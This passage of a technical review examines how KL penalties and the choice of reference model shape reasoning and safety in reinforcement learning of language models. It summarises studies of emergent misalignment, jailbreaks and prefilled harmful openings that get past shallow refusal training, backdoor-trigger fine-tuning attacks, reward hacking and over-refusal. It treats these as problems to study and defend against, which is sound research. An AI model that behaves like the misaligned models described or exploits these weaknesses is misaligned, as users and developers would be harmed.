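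The eight runs also limit what we can credit to the starting checkpoint as a reference. NVIDIA replaced the reference with a more recent copy of the policy before the second run, so the penalty held the policy near DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B only in the first. In the third run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop, despite a weak KL penalty towards a model that usually stopped. Liu and colleagues fixed this by penalising responses that didn't end properly.

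Other experiments partly support NVIDIA's view. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that a penalty with β = 0.005 moderately reduced collapse in the same family of distilled 1.5B models. But its reward was the model's own certainty, which lowers entropy far more directly than a reward for correct answers does. *AGPO* (2026) found the pattern NVIDIA would predict for a base model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 30.1% at β = 0 to 29.2% at 0.0005 and 28.5% at 0.001. However, these differences are small, the experiment used a modified form of GRPO, and performance without the penalty declined when training continued for hundreds of steps.

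*Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), by contrast, found that removing the KL penalty made relatively little difference to accuracy when training Qwen3-1.7B, which, judging by its name, is the version Alibaba had already tuned as an assistant. GRPO without the penalty raised average maths accuracy from 41.5% to 54.0%. The two results are compatible because NVIDIA was concerned with much longer training, but a tuned starting model evidently doesn't always need a penalty.

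Only *ARMOR* (2026) compares two references for what appears to be the same policy. It first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until just before its validation score began to fall, and saved that checkpoint. Further training with this checkpoint as the reference was stable but brought no more improvement. With the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated rapidly. This is what we'd expect if the policy already reasons much better than the base model, since the penalty then pulls it towards a weaker model from the first step. The comparison is fairly direct evidence for a reasoning-tuned reference, though *ARMOR* reports the base-model run only in a one-sentence footnote.

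### The stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published scores for three checkpoints between R1-Zero and the finished DeepSeek-R1, which allow a rough check on whether tuned behaviour survives reasoning training. Dev1 was fine-tuned on a few thousand edited reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems turned Dev1 into Dev2. A much larger round of fine-tuning, on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, produced Dev3, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on mixed prompts produced R1. The table gives scores from *DeepSeek-R1*, in percent.

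| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

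The step from Dev1 to Dev2 is the most informative because it used only reinforcement learning. AIME accuracy rose by 15 points, while IF-Eval stayed almost the same. Results on conversation were mixed, with ArenaHard falling by 3.8 points and AlpacaEval rising by 5.7. DeepSeek judges that reasoning training had little influence on benchmarks of user preference.

So a tuned model can learn to reason much better without losing its ability to follow instructions. The evidence that the reference was responsible is much weaker. Dev1 was also the starting checkpoint, and it served as the reference only briefly, because DeepSeek replaced the reference every 400 steps. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language at this stage. As with R1-Zero, no matching run used a different reference or none. Instruction following may also not be very fragile under this kind of training. In the experiments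 by Zeng and colleagues, IF-Eval scores rose in all ten base models during maths training, even though β was very small and the reference was probably poor at following instructions.

The other steps are even weaker evidence about the reference, because each changed the data or the reward, and some changed the starting weights. IF-Eval rose by 25 points between R1-Zero and Dev1, but Dev1 was fine-tuned separately. R1 scored far above Dev3 on both conversational benchmarks after a stage that added general instructions and preference-based rewards. A tuned reference can't explain gains of that size.

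### Tülu 3 and its successors

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its recipes in unusual detail, including how it chose β. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR. Its models went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning came last, on about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half requests with constraints that a program could check.

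In experiments starting from a DPO checkpoint, Ai2 tried β values of 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, and sometimes also 0.005 and 0.001. These values aren't directly comparable with the 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. A correct answer in *Tulu 3* earned a reward of 10, so a β of 0.05 has the same weight as 0.005 would with a reward of 1. Ai2 also used PPO, which sums the penalty over the whole response.

Lower values of β let the policy move further from its starting model. This usually lowered its average score across all of Ai2's benchmarks, except in one set of runs. Moving further also didn't necessarily earn more reward in training on the maths problems. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, compared with 87.6% for the released model, but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. These results are probably the best evidence that staying near a good tuned model preserves general ability.

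Ai2 also started some runs from the SFT model that came before the DPO checkpoint. With the same β, these runs reached the same training reward but moved further from their starting model, and they usually did worse on test problems. This comparison favors the better of two tuned references, but the starting checkpoint changed along with the reference, and a better model would likely finish ahead even without a penalty.

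*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied much the same recipe to Ai2's own base models, with β values from 0.03 to 0.1. *Olmo 3* (2025) again began reinforcement learning from a DPO checkpoint but dropped the KL term. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning. The tests changed between generations, so each score is comparable only with the other score in its cell.

| Model | β | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
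|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.05 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.1 → 82.4 | 33.5 → 34.5 | 87.2 → 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.07 or 0.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 49.6 → 49.8 | 89.0 → 88.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.05 or 0.07 | 30.3 → 32.5 | 73.0 → 72.3 | 27.9 → 29.1 | 93.7 → 93.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.1 and 0.03 | 35.2 → 39.2 | 80.2 → 82.6 | 38.3 → 39.5 | 90.3 → 89.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.1 | 46.8 → 49.7 | 83.8 → 85.6 | 44.1 → 42.8 | 91.9 → 85.9 |
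| Olmo 3 Think 7B | none | 92.4 → 95.1 | 75.9 → 88.2 | 50.6 → 52.1 | 67.7 → 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | none | 95.9 → 96.1 | 80.6 → 89.0 | 78.6 → 74.2 | 65.3 → 68.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | none | 95.9 → 96.2 | 80.6 → 93.8 | 78.6 → 69.1 | 65.3 → 83.6 |

(Ai2 gives two different values of β for Tülu 3 70B and for OLMo 2 7B. OLMo 2 13B went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, and the middle one used the lower value.)

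IFEval is weak evidence about preservation here, because all of these recipes included training on instruction following. AlpacaEval is more useful for the five models with a penalty, since their reward covered only maths and checkable constraints. None of their AlpacaEval scores changed by more than 1.3 points. Without a penalty, Olmo 3 Think 32B lost 4.4 points after 750 steps and 9.5 points after the longer run that produced Olmo 3.1, though the smaller Olmo 3 model gained slightly. These results are roughly what we'd expect if a tuned reference protects conversational manner, but Olmo 3 also had different data and trained on much longer reasoning.

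Something other than the KL penalty probably kept the Tülu 3 70B policy close to its reference. The KL stayed well below 1 for the whole run, so even at the larger reported β, the penalty was less than 0.7, compared with a reward of 10 for each correct answer. Ai2 suspects that the low learning rate was responsible, and the KL had exploded in an earlier attempt with a higher rate.

Safety scores fell in all five models trained with a penalty and rose in all three trained without one, the opposite of what the argument implies. OLMo 2 32B lost 6 points even though its β of 0.1 was the largest in Ai2's sweep. The loss in Tülu 3 8B came mostly from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Its score on one jailbreak test fell from 69.7% to 62.0%, while its score on HarmBench, which uses more standard harmful requests, hardly changed. A reference that usually refuses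 therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on maths and constraints will keep refusing.

### What else a tuned reference holds in place

If fine-tuning has narrowed the range of solutions a model writes, a penalty towards that model helps keep the range narrow. *K2-Think* (2025) reports a related problem with tuned starting checkpoints. Reinforcement learning from its fine-tuned model improved AIME 2024 accuracy by only about 5%, compared with nearly 40% when the same recipe started from Qwen2.5-32B. The run from the fine-tuned model also levelled off early and sometimes got worse. It still produced the better model, and a strong start leaves less room to improve, so the smaller gain alone isn't a reason to avoid fine-tuning.

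The penalty also does little to preserve the reference's variety. *ARMOR* points out that this direction of the KL divergence penalises responses that are unlikely under the reference, but not the loss of valid responses that the reference would have given. Suppose the reference divides its probability equally among four methods of solving a problem. A policy that uses only one of them has a divergence of log 4, or about 1.4 nats. A policy that switches to a fifth method, to which the reference gives a probability of one in a million, has a divergence of about 13.8 nats, roughly ten times as much.

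In *CARE-RFT* (2026), a penalty towards the reference preserved factual accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), but gains on MATH were smaller than without the penalty. *CARE-RFT* argues that the penalty forbids exploration wherever the reference gives a token a very low probability, because the penalty there has no upper limit. This overstates the effect at the small coefficients common in reasoning work. At β = 0.001, the 13.8 nats for the fifth method add only about 0.014 to the penalty, even when it covers the whole response, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. At β = 0.1 they add 1.4, which is more than that reward.

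A tuned reference also preserves the faults of its fine-tuning data. Ai2 noticed that some of its synthetic examples mentioned a date cutoff, and that these examples were associated with models inventing cutoff dates and opening responses with "As an AI language model". It filtered them out for the 1B and 32B versions of OLMo 2, but had already released the 7B and 13B versions.

Some inherited traits are deliberate. R1-Zero tends to write "we" in its reasoning or to avoid first-person pronouns, while DeepSeek-R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek chose the first-person style for its fine-tuning examples because users find it more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. A reward for correct answers wouldn't fix this, and a KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model would work against later attempts to change the style.

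## The case for a safety-tuned reference

The instruction-tuned models that Ai2 used as references scored between 87% and 94% on its safety tests, yet every policy it held to one of them with a KL penalty became less safe. An obvious response is to choose the reference for its behavior. If the frozen model refuses the requests that the developer wants refused, and otherwise behaves as the developer would like, a policy that departs from that behavior gets a larger penalty.

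Suppose a policy has lost most of its refusals and now refuses a harmful prompt only 1% of the time. If we count only whether a response refuses, the policy's divergence is about 1.5 nats from a reference that refuses 80% of the time and 4.5 nats from one that refuses 99% of the time. The stricter reference about triples the penalty, provided training applies the penalty to prompts like this one.

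Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, give some evidence that distance from a safe model is worth penalising. They safety-trained a Mistral model and Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with many settings and no KL penalty. The further a model moved from its safety-tuned checkpoint, the lower its safety reward, although larger models lost less. This is only a correlation, and aggressive fine-tuning could increase divergence and damage safety by separate routes. Helpfulness also fell, and nearly collapsed beyond a divergence of about 0.3 nats per token.

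### Instruction-tuned is not the same as safety-tuned

Instruction-tuned models vary widely in how much safety training they have had. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose Mistral-v0.1-Instruct for their experiments because it has no built-in guardrails, and they describe Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as lacking strong ones. To get safety-tuned versions, they trained both with reinforcement learning on 1,000 harmful prompts and, to discourage needless refusals, 1,000 harmless ones.

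In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as their example of a "safety-aligned" model, comparing it with its base model to find out what safety training changes. So when a paper reports a penalty towards an "aligned" reference, the reference is often an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Results with such a model may understate what a properly safety-tuned one could do. They may also be weak evidence about refusals if the reference was not very good at refusing.

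### A penalty against emergent misalignment

The most detailed test of a penalty towards a safe model concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples causes harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. For instance, a model trained on code with hidden security flaws may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from weakened refusal, where fine-tuning makes a model comply with harmful requests it used to decline.

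Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four such datasets. One contained insecure code, and the others contained subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. The loss was

$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL},
$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss for imitating the examples and the second is the divergence from the original model, computed on the same examples. Because this λ is weighed against an imitation loss, its values can't be compared directly with β in reinforcement learning.

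After training, the model answered eight open-ended questions, each in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Kaczér and colleagues also asked the model held-out questions from the training domain to measure how well it had learned the narrow behaviour. The table gives the results, as percentages of answers, without a penalty and with λ = 0.1.

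| Training data | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training domain | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 → 0.4 | 51.6 → 25.7 | 19.0 → 0.6 |
| Legal | 25.3 → 2.2 | 22.7 → 8.7 | 22.7 → 2.3 |
| Medical | 19.8 → 1.6 | 51.7 → 35.8 | 11.2 → 0.5 |
| Security | 26.3 → 2.0 | 16.8 → 6.6 | 19.4 → 1.8 |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment on every dataset, though none of the models quite returned to the original model's 0.08%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct showed a similar pattern. After training on the legal data, 40.8% of its general answers were misaligned without the penalty and 5.8% with it.

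Some of this benefit may come from the model learning less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), broad misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell, and no learning-rate schedule produced much less of it at the same training loss. The narrow behaviour also weakened in all four penalised runs above.

However, the runs at lower weights suggest that the penalty does more than slow learning. At λ = 0.03 on the medical data, broad misalignment fell from 19.8% to 10.3%, while misalignment on medical questions stayed at about 52%. On the code data, the same weight cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the narrow behaviour almost unchanged. On the security data, it roughly halved broad misalignment, from 26.3% to 13.8%, while the narrow behaviour fell only from 16.8% to 15.1%. But on the legal data, broad misalignment was still 18.4% at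 λ = 0.03. It almost disappeared at λ = 0.3, but at that weight the model also learned almost none of the bad legal advice.

The measurements are somewhat fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that scores for the same answers can change substantially with the judge or the threshold. Kaczér and colleagues rescored some of their answers with GPT-4o and found that the ranking of methods held, although the absolute scores could shift. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that differences in response length explained most of why a few good examples appeared to realign misaligned models almost at once. The reductions in the table are too large and consistent for these problems to account for them, but the exact percentages are less certain.

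### What the penalty costs

A penalty towards a safe model resists useful changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning. If + and × are swapped, for example, then 4 + 2 equals 8. At λ = 0.1, the penalised model scored 0%, 1% and 0% on three versions of the task, the same as before training, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 30%, 34% and 38%. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the penalised model scored 48% and ordinary fine-tuning 37%.

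The penalty alone would not lead us to expect complete failure. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of one in a million to the token that the new rule requires. Minimising the combined loss for that token at λ = 0.1 would still raise its probability to about 0.69. An answer needs several such tokens, so we would expect a lower score than with ordinary fine-tuning, but not zero. Each score comes from a single run, and some aspect of the training, such as stopping after one pass through the data, may have contributed to the failure.

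The penalty did not reduce performance on a more realistic task. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that post-training data rarely includes. The original model scored 0%, the ordinarily fine-tuned model 41.6% and the penalised model 44.6%. Perhaps this is because finding an answer in a passage is a familiar task even in an unfamiliar language, while the swapped operators contradict something the model already knows. Learning to reason at length is probably closer to the Faroese task, since it mostly extends what the model can already do.

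Kaczér and colleagues also ran a small test with GRPO, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% at β = 0.1, averaged over three runs. The 3-point difference is within the noise, because the evaluation used only 100 problems and the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Larger coefficients clearly reduced accuracy, to 78.3% at β = 0.3 and 61.3% at β = 1, which is lower than before training.

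Even the smallest of these coefficients is 100 times the β of 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, so typical reasoning runs should lose very little accuracy by using a safe reference. It's unclear whether they would gain any safety, because the GRPO test measured only accuracy and the misalignment results all come from supervised fine-tuning, mostly from single runs. The training examples in those fine-tuning runs were harmful, so the penalty directly opposed what they taught. A reward for correct maths doesn't teach harmful behaviour in the same way, and any damage to safety would be a side effect.

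Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results from mixing in ordinary examples of good behaviour, equal to 5% of the training data, rather than from the penalty. They chose examples to which the original model assigned a much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and removed refusals. This reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average in the 7B model and left the narrow behaviour almost intact. Alternating GRPO with batches of randomly chosen good examples gave 91.3% accuracy, slightly above plain GRPO.

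The penalty still had some advantages. Models trained with it gave incoherent answers to at most 2.3% of general questions, compared with 11% to 15% for the mixed-data method. At 32B, the penalty left less misalignment than the 5% mixture on three of the four datasets, including the medical data (2.5% against 7.9%). The mixture needed more added data to match the penalty.

### When the penalty is lifted

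A model trained safely under a KL penalty may not stay safe if training continues without it. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but that it spread again after very little further training without the penalty.

Their explanation is that becoming generally misaligned is easier than becoming misaligned in only one domain. General misalignment needs a smaller change to the weights and is more stable. The penalty can keep a model that gives bad medical advice well behaved otherwise, but once the penalty is removed, more training on the same data tends to push the model towards general misalignment.

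This is a serious limitation for a safe reference, because reasoning models usually go through several stages of training, and a later stage may use a different reference or none. Other people may also fine-tune the released model without any penalty. But the finding concerns models that trained on harmful examples throughout. A policy that learned only maths under the penalty might have no partly suppressed misbehaviour that could later spread.

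### Safety training a few tokens deep

A KL penalty can discourage harmful text only where the reference gives it a low probability. For many safety-tuned models, that is mainly in the first few tokens of a harmful response. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and a Gemma chat model with their base models on harmful answers. The per-token divergence between each chat model's predictions and its base model's was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

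Qi and colleagues also found that a base model can seem safe if its response starts with a refusal. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when they made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", because the natural continuation of such an opening is a refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed by making refusal openings likely and changing little else. A model trained this way is vulnerable to an attacker who supplies a different opening. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time when 40 tokens were.

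*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to models learning refusals almost entirely from their opening tokens. Once a response has begun as a refusal, the model already predicts that it will continue as one, so the later tokens contribute little to the gradient.

Suppose, for example, that a reference gives the opening of a harmful answer a probability of one in a thousand, and the policy now writes that opening every time. The log-ratio for the opening is 6.9 nats. If the reference would then continue the harmful answer, the rest of the response adds almost nothing. If it instead had a 50% chance of breaking off to refuse at each of the next 100 tokens, a policy that always continues would add about 0.69 nats per token, or 69 nats. The KL penalty for the same harmful answer is therefore about 11 times as large with the second reference, even though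 both references refuse equally often in an ordinary test.

### Holding only the tokens that matter

If safety depends on a few tokens, a developer could hold those tokens tightly and leave the rest free. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that multiplies the ordinary gradient at token *t* by

$$
w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right),
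$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start of training the two models agree and the weight is 1. As the policy makes a token more likely than the aligned model does, the weight shrinks and learning at that position slows. Qi and colleagues show that the same loss can come from a reinforcement learning objective with a separate KL coefficient for each position.

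*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* sets $\beta_t$, which controls how strongly fine-tuning holds the policy to the aligned model at token $t$, to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If the policy has made a token ten times as likely as the aligned model does, the weight on that token's gradient is about 0.02 at the third token but 0.89 at the fiftieth.

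The table compares ordinary and constrained fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful responses to at most 1.7% of test requests. The first three datasets are deliberate attacks. Task scores are accuracy for GSM8K and overlap with a reference answer for the other two. All figures are percentages.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful responses, ordinary → constrained | Task score, ordinary → constrained |
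|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 → 4.6 | |
| Training to be absolutely obedient | 79.5 → 8.1 | |
| Hidden trigger for harmful answers | 90.9 → 10.9 | |
| Samsum (summaries) | 23.4 → 3.2 | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4 → 3.2 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 3.3 → 2.0 | 41.7 → 37.4 |

The constraint was effective against attacks and reduced performance only slightly on two of the harmless tasks, but the loss was larger on maths. Ordinary fine-tuning raised GSM8K accuracy by 16 points from 25.5%, and the constraint made that gain about a quarter smaller while improving safety slightly. Gemma lost nothing on the same task, so the loss may be specific to the Llama model.

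Later work selects tokens by identity rather than position. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on harmful prompts and picked the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most, including "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same with random tokens had almost no effect. The researchers then applied a KL penalty to only those tokens during fine-tuning. They argue that a weak penalty on every token lets safety degrade, while a strong one prevents the model from learning the task. Across four model families, with up to 10% harmful training data, their method kept attack success at 6–9% on one benchmark and 14–30% on another, with accuracy similar to ordinary fine-tuning.

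Wang and colleagues also address a weakness of the reference itself. The reference predicts each token from the text so far. If that text is already harmful, even a safe model may give refusal words a low probability, and the penalty then carries little information about safety. To correct for this, they calculate the reference's predictions again without the user's prompt and mix the two sets of predictions.

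*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses a separate set of safety examples for the same purpose. On those examples, it measures the divergence in the opposite direction, from the aligned model to the policy. This heavily penalises a policy that stops giving responses the aligned model would give, such as refusals.

These methods would need some adaptation for reasoning models. A reasoning model's first tokens belong to its chain of thought, and the tokens that determine whether it refuses may come much later. Protecting the first five tokens would probably preserve the start of that chain of thought but do little to preserve its refusals.

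The alternative is a reference with deeper safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, along with ordinary requests. When a response already began with 40 harmful tokens, the rate of harmful responses fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, while the model's AlpacaEval score dropped only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. For reasoning models, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes safety training that made the model diverge strongly from the base model throughout its responses to safety prompts, but very little on general prompts. Such a model looks like a good reference, since it should penalise harmful text throughout a response and interfere little elsewhere. However, none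 of the three papers tested its model as a KL reference.

### Building robustness into the checkpoint

A penalty protects a policy only while it is in force. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead change the original safety training, so that the checkpoint it produces can withstand later fine-tuning of any kind. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a certain KL distance could have. For a given policy $\pi_\theta$, the worst such neighbour is

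$$
Q(y)\propto\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{-r(y)/\lambda}.
$$

This is the reward-tilted formula for the optimal policy with the sign reversed, so low-reward responses become more likely. The λ here is unrelated to Kaczér's and sets how far the neighbour can move, with smaller values allowing more movement. With a KL penalty towards the model that preceded safety training, the objective becomes

$$
-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),
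$$

averaged over prompts. As λ grows, the first term approaches the ordinary average reward.

For example, one policy's responses might all earn 0.9, while another's earn 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Ordinary training treats the two policies as equal. At λ = 0.2, the first still scores 0.9 but the second scores about 0.45, because a small shift in its behaviour would make the failures much more common.

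Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B models with FRPO and with plain GRPO, and the two methods gave equally safe models at first. After ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models, even though they had learned the maths just as well. The FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K, compared with 55.5% for the GRPO version. The FRPO models also stayed safer after reinforcement learning for helpfulness, although the models that kept the most safety gained slightly less helpfulness.

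FRPO also helps preserve abilities other than safety. Qwen2.5-Math-7B models trained on maths with either GRPO or FRPO scored 73.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems. After fine-tuning on code, the GRPO model's score fell to 42.3%, while the best FRPO model's fell only to 64.5%, and the two models were equally good at programming.

Sabbaghi and colleagues found that lowering β during safety training with FRPO produced policies that better withstood later fine-tuning. Holding the policy close to the earlier, less safe model apparently makes a robust policy harder to find. A developer might therefore want a weak penalty during safety training and a stronger one afterwards, with the new safety-tuned checkpoint as the reference. Sabbaghi and colleagues did not test that combination, and none of their safety experiments involved later training with verifiable rewards.

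### Preserving over-refusal

A safety-tuned reference may also refuse harmless requests. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model called Deepthought-8B to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal. Afterwards, neither model complied with any plainly harmful request in the test, and both were harder to jailbreak. But both also became much less helpful on XSTest, a set of harmless requests, some of which sound harmful. Jin and colleagues attribute this to indiscriminate refusal. In a related experiment, models received detailed safety rules in the prompt, and Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules made them focus on words such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

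A model like this would score very well on a test of harmful requests, and a developer who looked only at that score might choose it as the reference. If the reference refuses a harmless request 30% of the time, and the reward doesn't depend on the answer, the optimal policy also refuses 30% of the time. The token-wise methods could have the same fault. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of boosting their 50 safety tokens on harmful prompts, but that test can't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones.

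The objection rests on the formula, since neither Jin's team nor Wang's trained a policy towards an over-refusing reference and measured what the policy inherited. Over-refusal is also fairly easy to correct once someone has noticed it. With a reward of 1 for answering the harmless request and β = 0.1, the optimal policy's refusal rate falls from 30% to about 0.002%. Better safety training also helps, as models lost much less helpfulness when Jin and colleagues replaced the fixed refusals with reasoning about example cases.

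The paper's final method uses reinforcement learning on unsafe requests, with a KL penalty towards an earlier version of the model. The penalty helps prevent excessive caution here because the earlier model is more helpful.

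## The case for a moving reference, or none

A developer picks a base, instruction-tuned or safety-tuned reference before training begins. Long reasoning training changes a policy a great deal, so the developer may not want to hold it near any model chosen in advance. The developer can keep the KL penalty but replace the reference during training with a recent copy of the policy, which is called a reference reset, or drop the reference by setting the KL coefficient β to zero.

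### What a reset changes

A run usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the penalty is zero. As the reward moves the policy away, the pull back towards the reference grows until the two balance. The policy then stops improving, even if it still makes many mistakes. Resetting the reference to the current policy brings the distance back to zero, and the policy can move again. With resets, the penalty limits how far the policy can move before the next reset rather than over the whole run.

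In an earlier example, a reference that was right 20% of the time gave an optimal policy that was right about 40% of the time at β = 1. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next optimal policy is right about 65% of the time, and two more resets raise this to about 83% and then 93%.

The calculation for R1-Zero's 400-step schedule is one case of a general rule. With *k* resets, training has *k* + 1 stretches. If every stretch reaches its optimum, each one multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, so the first reference $\pi_0$ leads to the final policy

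$$
\pi_{k+1}(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{(k+1)\,r(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta/(k+1)}\right).
$$

This is the optimal policy for a single run with $\pi_0$ as the reference and a coefficient of β/(*k* + 1). In the example, three resets at β = 1 give the same 93% as one run at β = 0.25.

If real training reached these optima, a developer could skip the resets and choose a smaller β instead. Any advantage of resets must therefore come from the path training takes, or from where it ends before reaching an optimum.

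### Resets in reasoning runs

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* resets the reference because the KL term may increasingly dominate the loss during training, making updates smaller and smaller. But the size of a term in the loss is a poor guide to its effect on the weights. The advantages within a GRPO group sum to zero, so just after the policy generates a new batch, the reward part of the loss averages zero and even a tiny KL term dominates it.

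The gradient of K3, the KL estimate that NVIDIA used, pushes each sampled token up in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. This ratio averages 1 over the policy's own samples, however far the policy has moved. At NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, the average push is therefore about 0.0001, compared with advantages of around 1. The pushes from the reward partly cancel, so the penalty could still matter late in training, when there is little left to learn. K3 can also occasionally push very hard, when the policy samples a token that it has made much less likely than the reference does. A reset removes these large pushes as well, which may be part of why it restores stability.

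NVIDIA reports that scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell sharply when it extended its first run without a reset. After a reset, with the same settings, validation scores continued to improve. However, each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of each update. Some later resets also coincided with changes to the training settings. NVIDIA reports no run that replaced only the reference, so the improvement may not have come from the new reference.

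NVIDIA reset the reference when validation scores fell or stopped rising. Zhang and colleagues, who found the missing weight in GRPO's KL term, automated the decision by replacing the reference after a set number of updates or when a moving average of the KL per token passes a target. They trained Qwen3-4B with four versions of their method and compared them with DAPO, which uses no reference. After 400 steps, the four versions scored between 47.0% and 52.6% on the 2025 AIME, and DAPO scored 44.7%. Three of the four also beat DAPO on the 2024 AIME. A penalty towards a moving reference is therefore compatible with strong results, but it may not explain the higher scores, because the methods also differ in how they compute and clip the gradient.

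### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

The best test of resets comes from preference training with a learned reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) trained models on TL;DR, the task of summarising Reddit posts. A "gold" reward model replaced human judges and labelled the data for training an ordinary reward model, which then scored the policy. The gold model also judged the final summaries, so the researchers could distinguish real improvement from exploitation of the ordinary reward model.

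They reset the reference every 200 steps and tuned β separately for each method. For Pythia 1B, a small open model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. They also tested resets on AlpacaFarm, a set of general requests, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. The table shows the percentage of the policy's responses that the judge preferred to a reference answer.

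| Task | Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Pythia 1B | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| TL;DR | Pythia 2.8B | 68.5 | 76.4 |
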